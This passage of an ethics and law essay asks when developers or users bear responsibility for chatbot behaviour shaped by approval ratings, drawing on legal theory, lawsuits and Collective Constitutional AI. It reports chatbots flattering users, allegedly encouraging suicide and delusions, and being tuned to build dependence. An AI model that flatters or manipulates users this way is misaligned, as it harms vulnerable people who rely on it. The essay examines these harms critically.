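Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and want someone to audit them. Defaults could matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 users would prefer encouragement and 40 candour, but only one in ten of those who dislike the default ever changes it. Then 96 people get encouragement if that is the default, and 94 get candour if the developer picks candour instead. Users have the same settings menu either way, but the developer's choice of default determines what 90 of them get. We can't infer from the savings studies how many chatbot users change their settings, but a developer can't assume that people who leave a setting alone have chosen it.

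An opt-in also has to be informed. "Friendly" sounds like it describes only tone, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. If that were true of a company's friendly setting, users who picked it would be accepting more errors without knowing it. To label the setting honestly, the developer would have to disclose this. Alternatively, it could make the model warm without the added errors.

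The developer could avoid setting a default by asking every new user to choose. Sunstein and Thaler point out that forcing people to choose is somewhat paternalistic, since some people would rather not choose. New users may also not know which style suits them. The developer could show them both kinds of comment on their own writing and ask again after a month.

People can also use settings to bind themselves. Sunstein and Thaler describe a plan in which employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises. Many joined, and although they could leave at any time, few did. The novelist might similarly ask for candour and require a day's notice before the chatbot goes back to praise. Sugden accepts that some people want such constraints but thinks they are exceptional, and he would ask why her choice in the afternoon should override her wish for comfort at midnight. A day's notice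 is a reasonable compromise, because she can still change her mind, but the change won't take effect during a bad night.

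## When does responsibility pass from the developer to the users?

The novelist who asks her chatbot for candour, and makes it wait a day before it goes back to praise, has taken on much of the responsibility for its comments. The borrower hasn't, even though she gave the reply about her loan a thumbs-up. In both cases the developer could say it gave people what they asked for. We should take this defence seriously, because other people's choices often limit what we have to answer for. For example, a librarian does nothing wrong by lending a reader a bad novel that the reader requested.

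### How another person's choice can limit one's own responsibility

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal link between a first person's act and the harm that follows. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs somebody, the buyer, not the shop, caused the injury. The link survives if the second person was a small child, acted under threat or misunderstood the situation. It can also survive if the first person had a duty to prevent that very act. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he left his customer's house unlocked when he went out, although the thief had chosen freely to steal.

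This account helps developers less than it seems to. The buyer of the knife acts after the shop, but when a developer trains on approval, users click first, and the developer then trains the model and decides to release it. So the developer performs the last free and informed act before the chatbot starts flattering people. Users do act last when they follow the chatbot's advice, as the borrower does when she signs for the loan. But she signs because she thinks the interest is about 2% a year, so her act isn't informed.

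A second account relies on consent. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the legal maxim that people who consent to something can't complain that it wrongs them. A boxer who agrees to a fight can't complain about being punched. But he hasn't consented to a weight hidden in his opponent's glove, and his consent doesn't allow either man to hit a spectator. By this standard, a thumbs-up is very limited consent. It shows that a user liked a reply she had already received. She hasn't agreed that the next model should flatter her, and she can't agree on behalf of its other users.

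T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), puts more weight on the conditions in which people choose. He imagines officials who have to dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer. They fence off the site and warn the residents, but one resident goes in out of curiosity and breathes the fumes. Scanlon thinks the officials may have done all they should, because they gave people a good enough chance to avoid the danger. By the same reasoning, a developer that labelled its praise as encouragement and made candid answers easy to get might have done enough, even for a user who ignored both. A developer that did neither couldn't excuse itself by pointing to the user's choice.

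These accounts differ, but together they base responsibility on whether people consented, knew what they were consenting to, had real alternatives and put only themselves at risk. They also allow for shared responsibility. Two burglars who plan a job together are each fully responsible for it, so a user can become responsible for something without relieving the developer of responsibility. The man who asks for a cruel message to a former colleague is to blame for sending it, and a developer that trained its chatbot to write such messages well is also to blame.

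### Foresight, control and profit

Developers can often foresee the results of the training, they control what it aims at, and they earn money from it. All three facts count against responsibility passing to users.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a simple test of carelessness in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A person is careless if she skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of an injury multiplied by the loss *L* it would cause:

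$$B < P \times L$$

The formula shows why scale matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update reaches 500 million people and that one in a million will lose $10,000 by following a flattering reply. The developer can't know who they are, but it can expect about 500 people to lose a total of $5 million. If a $1 million test would prevent half of that loss, skipping the test is careless.

Foreseeing what a particular user will do is much harder. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That may be a good answer about one man, but it would be weaker if a developer's own tests had shown that its model tended to encourage violent users.

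The developer also has far more control than any single user. It chooses the approval signal, its weight and how strongly to optimise the model, and it sees the combined result before release. A user who adds one thumbs-up to a million others has almost no influence and usually can't see the total. Users may together have had a large effect on the model, but no single user could have prevented it.

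Profiting from a product doesn't by itself make a company responsible for how people use it, just as a baker who sells cake isn't responsible for everything his customers eat. Profit matters more when it comes from the feature that does the harm. If a lonely man would like to spend less time with a companion bot, and the company earns more because he can't, the company has a strong reason not to change the bot. It's also fairer for the company to bear the cost than for him, since it can spread that cost across all its customers.

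### Six tests for a transfer

These considerations suggest six tests. A developer could apply them before it claims that users are responsible for some feature of a model's behaviour.

1. **Knowledge:** users know what the developer is optimising and that their reactions help to shape it.
2. **Alternatives:** they can get different behaviour without giving up much else.
3. **Independence:** they formed the preference without the product's help.
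4. **Reflection:** they endorse the result after thinking about it with the relevant facts.
5. **Third parties:** the behaviour does no wrongful harm to people who never chose it.
6. **Acceptable rule:** the people affected, including those in the minority, could accept the way the developer combines everyone's reactions.

Consider three products. A spelling tool can flag a mistake with "Did you mean *separate*?" or "Incorrect spelling", and its developer adopts whichever wording users prefer. A general assistant's developer trains it on thumbs-ups across every subject. A companion bot plays a friend or lover, and its developer trains it to maximise the share of users still active after 30 days.

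| | Spelling tool's tone | General assistant, thumbs-ups | Companion bot, retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Passes with a line of explanation | Usually fails, since a click feels like a comment on one reply | Fails unless the company says it trains for return visits |
| Alternatives | Passes if there is a setting | Partly passes, though rivals may train in the same way | Weak, because leaving can mean losing a relationship |
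| Independence | Passes, since people already have views on rudeness | Uncertain | Doubtful, since attachment grows with use |
| Reflection | Passes | Passes for layout, fails for the loan | Varies from user to user |
| Third parties | Passes | Fails when it backs one side of a quarrel | Often passes, though family and friends may lose out |
| Acceptable rule | Passes, since little is at stake | Fails when a mild majority costs a minority something important | Doubtful, since people who leave in distress count only as lost users |

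The spelling tool's developer can fairly say that users chose its tone. But suppose users also gave higher ratings to a version that missed a third of their mistakes, because it made them feel like better spellers. They wouldn't know what they were rewarding, and few would endorse it on reflection, so the developer would be responsible for the missed mistakes. The tests therefore have to be applied to each behaviour separately, not to the product as a whole.

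The assistant's developer could use these tests to decide which matters to leave to users' votes. Votes on layout pass most of the tests, so users can decide how answers are laid out. Votes on answers about loans and family quarrels don't, so the developer needs other standards for those, such as accuracy and fairness to people outside the conversation. If the developer combines every thumbs-up into one score, it loses this distinction and can't pass responsibility for the results to users.

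The companion bot is the hardest case of the three because its users differ so much. A widower who knows that the developer wants him to return, has friends to see and enjoys talking to the bot in the evenings passes most of the tests, while a 15-year-old who believes the bot loves him passes almost none. If the same model serves both, the widower's informed choice doesn't excuse what the model does to the boy. The developer decided to train for retention and how carefully to check users' ages.

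### Where the tests conflict

Independence and reflection often lead to opposite conclusions. Someone who learned to love poetry at school may endorse the taste on reflection, but so may the novelist who has come to love praise after a year of flattery. If we required independence, people could never take responsibility for a taste they acquired from a product, but if we relied on reflection alone, a developer could create the approval that excuses it.

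Votes can also become less useful when users know that their thumbs-ups train the model. Some will vote strategically, just as voters exaggerate their preferences when they learn how an election works. A developer that doesn't tell users gets more spontaneous reactions, but then it can't say that they knowingly chose the result.

Giving people more alternatives can leave outsiders worse off. If the man who wants to push his sister out of the family business can choose an assistant that always takes his side, his added freedom makes him a more determined opponent for her. The third-party test can't forbid all harm to outsiders, though. A chatbot that honestly tells a woman to leave a violent husband makes him worse off, and he has no right to complain. The test therefore forbids only wrongful harm, and no approval signal can supply the moral judgement needed to decide which harms are wrongful.

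These tests serve different purposes, so adding up passes and failures would be a mistake. Knowledge, alternatives and the protection of third parties look like requirements, since each of the accounts above treats a choice made without them as weaker or as covering only the chooser. Independence and reflection work better as evidence of how far to trust the choice. Whether the rule is acceptable matters only when one model's behaviour applies to everybody, which is the usual case. Responsibility that has passed to users can also return to the developer, as it does when the developer removes the setting that gave users an alternative.

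### Is a feed that follows its users the company's own speech?

American courts have considered a version of the neutrality claim in disputes over social media feeds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate a company's expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents people from suing an online service over information that someone else provided. A company therefore benefits from the First Amendment if its feed is its own expression, but from Section 230 if the feed contains only other people's.

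*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. In a footnote, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online" and give users what they appear to want.

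The Court thus left open whether a platform is expressing anything when its algorithm only follows users' preferences. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes an example from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence, in which people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them. She thought the First Amendment protects that choice because the algorithm carries out a human decision. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

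The distinction is attractive but hard to maintain. A newspaper that prints whatever sells has an editorial policy, even if its owner has no opinions about the stories. In *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, Barthold calls the concurrence "wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads the majority opinion more narrowly and stresses that the government may regulate even protected curation if it has a valid interest. On either view, a company that calls its algorithm neutral weakens its claim to be expressing something through it.

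Under Section 230, neutrality has usually helped companies. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied a website immunity for making people looking for housing state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, because the site had helped to create the allegedly unlawful content. The court did protect the site's blank box, where users could write whatever they liked, and it described ordinary search engines as "neutral tools". In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the same court protected a site that had recommended a heroin discussion group to a man who later died of an overdose, because the site's tools treated all subjects alike. In both cases the court looked for even-handed procedure, without claiming that the effects were neutral.

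*Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc*, decided by another appeals court in August 2024, took a different approach. TikTok's algorithm had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression under *Moody*, they are also its own speech under Section 230, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. It noted that TikTok's algorithm was "not based solely on a user's online inputs", and that if Nylah had searched for the challenge herself, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's videos. The decision let much of her mother's lawsuit continue but didn't find TikTok liable.

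Critics attacked the step from the First Amendment to Section 230. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) points out that the phrase "first-party speech" never appears in *Moody*. The objection has force, because the editor of an anthology expresses herself by choosing the poems but doesn't become their author. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) accepts the result for a different reason, arguing that Section 230 shouldn't bar claims about harm from a company's own design, whether or not that design counts as speech.

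These cases make the neutrality claim awkward to use in court, because the more closely an algorithm follows its users, the better it fits the "neutral tools" defence and the exception for searches in *Anderson*, but the less certain its First Amendment protection becomes. Chatbots fit Section 230 less well than feeds do because they compose their own replies instead of passing on videos that other people made. Users' thumbs-ups influence those replies but don't make users the authors of them.

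### The lawsuits over chatbot design

Plaintiffs have therefore focused on how companies design chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the case, notes that the judge also kept the company's two founders as defendants.

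At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide. The judge's distinction between design and expression is still useful. Training for retention is a design decision, while a sentence about death in one conversation looks more like expression. Flattery is harder to classify because it consists of sentences but may result from the training objective.

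In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of the product caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). This argument resembles Hart and Honoré's idea that a second person's act can break the causal link. It would be stronger if the user were a calm adult who had deliberately defeated the safeguards, rather than a child in crisis, whose choices are least likely to be free and informed.

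In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits on 1 December.

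The coordinated cases depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, in which case the families would have to rely on theories such as negligence. The question was still open in December.

But calling a chatbot a service wouldn't shift responsibility to its users. A lawyer who tells a client only what he wants to hear has served him badly, even if the client is pleased. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a case that treats ChatGPT similarly, in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped someone represent themselves in court.

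Some cases concern people who never chose to use the chatbot. In one group of suits, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause the suit over Soelberg's death while a state court heard the one over his mother's. The ruling concerned how to handle parallel cases and did not settle whether OpenAI was responsible. In the same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked after a former girlfriend said he was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order gave her some influence over a chatbot whose ratings she had no part in.

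### The state actions of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states used the same outside lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence.

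The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, plus penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another, in which Texas calls the chatbot addictive to children. No court has yet decided whether these accusations are true.

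If the states prove that OpenAI misled people, users' approval of the product will be a poor defence. Liability under consumer protection law depends on what a company led its customers to believe, which is close to the knowledge test. A buyer who enjoys a drink labelled "sugar-free" can still complain when she learns it is full of sugar. Investigators are also looking at the objective itself. In June, 42 states demanded records about how OpenAI keeps users engaged and about ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

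Courts may eventually hold OpenAI liable for reasonable choices or clear it of liability for unreasonable ones. Strict liability can make a careful company pay damages, while the borrower's extra $1,241 is too small a loss to justify most lawsuits. A company can also limit its legal risk through its terms of use, but a clause that nobody reads doesn't give users the knowledge they need to take responsibility. A settlement doesn't settle who was morally responsible. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters a great deal to the families' lawyers, but it doesn't change who chose to train it on thumbs-ups.

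### Letting the public write the rules

Before training a chatbot, a developer could share the choice more openly by asking people how it should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a written list of principles that an AI judge applies during training, and used it to train a small model.

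The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half, but put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it did about as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on a test covering nine categories. So the public's principles were usable, at least in a small experiment.

The method also shows how much the organisers still decided. The voting software sorts participants into groups with similar opinions, and ranks each statement by a "group-aware consensus". Leaving aside a small adjustment for groups with few votes, it multiplies together the shares of each group that agree:

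$$C = \prod_{g} p_g$$

Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group has 755 supporters and a consensus score of 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A statement with 70% support in each group has only 700 supporters but scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so it ranks higher. The minority could reasonably welcome this rule because it protects them from being outvoted. But Anthropic chose the rule, along with the cut-off, the country and the wording of the final principles.

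The scheme does much better than thumbs-ups on several of the six tests. Participants knew they were helping to write rules for a chatbot, and they judged general principles instead of praise for themselves. The organisers recruited members of the public rather than users, so people like the sister could take part. But 1,000 Americans can't consent for users in other countries, and few would have known how a principle would work in practice. Nearly everyone can support both honesty and kindness, so it would reveal more to ask whether a chatbot should correct the borrower the night before her job interview, because participants would then have to say which matters more.

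Members of the public also share responsibility only to the extent that the developer lets their input affect the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge possible replies and then changed parts of its Model Spec. In both cases the company decided which results to adopt, so the participants had less responsibility than if they had made the decisions themselves.

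A developer could hand over more control by promising in advance to adopt any principle that reached a published level of support. It would have good reason to keep a veto over proposals that were dangerous or unfair to a minority, and it would be responsible for whether it used that veto. If it also had to explain each refusal in public, participants could see which decisions were their own.
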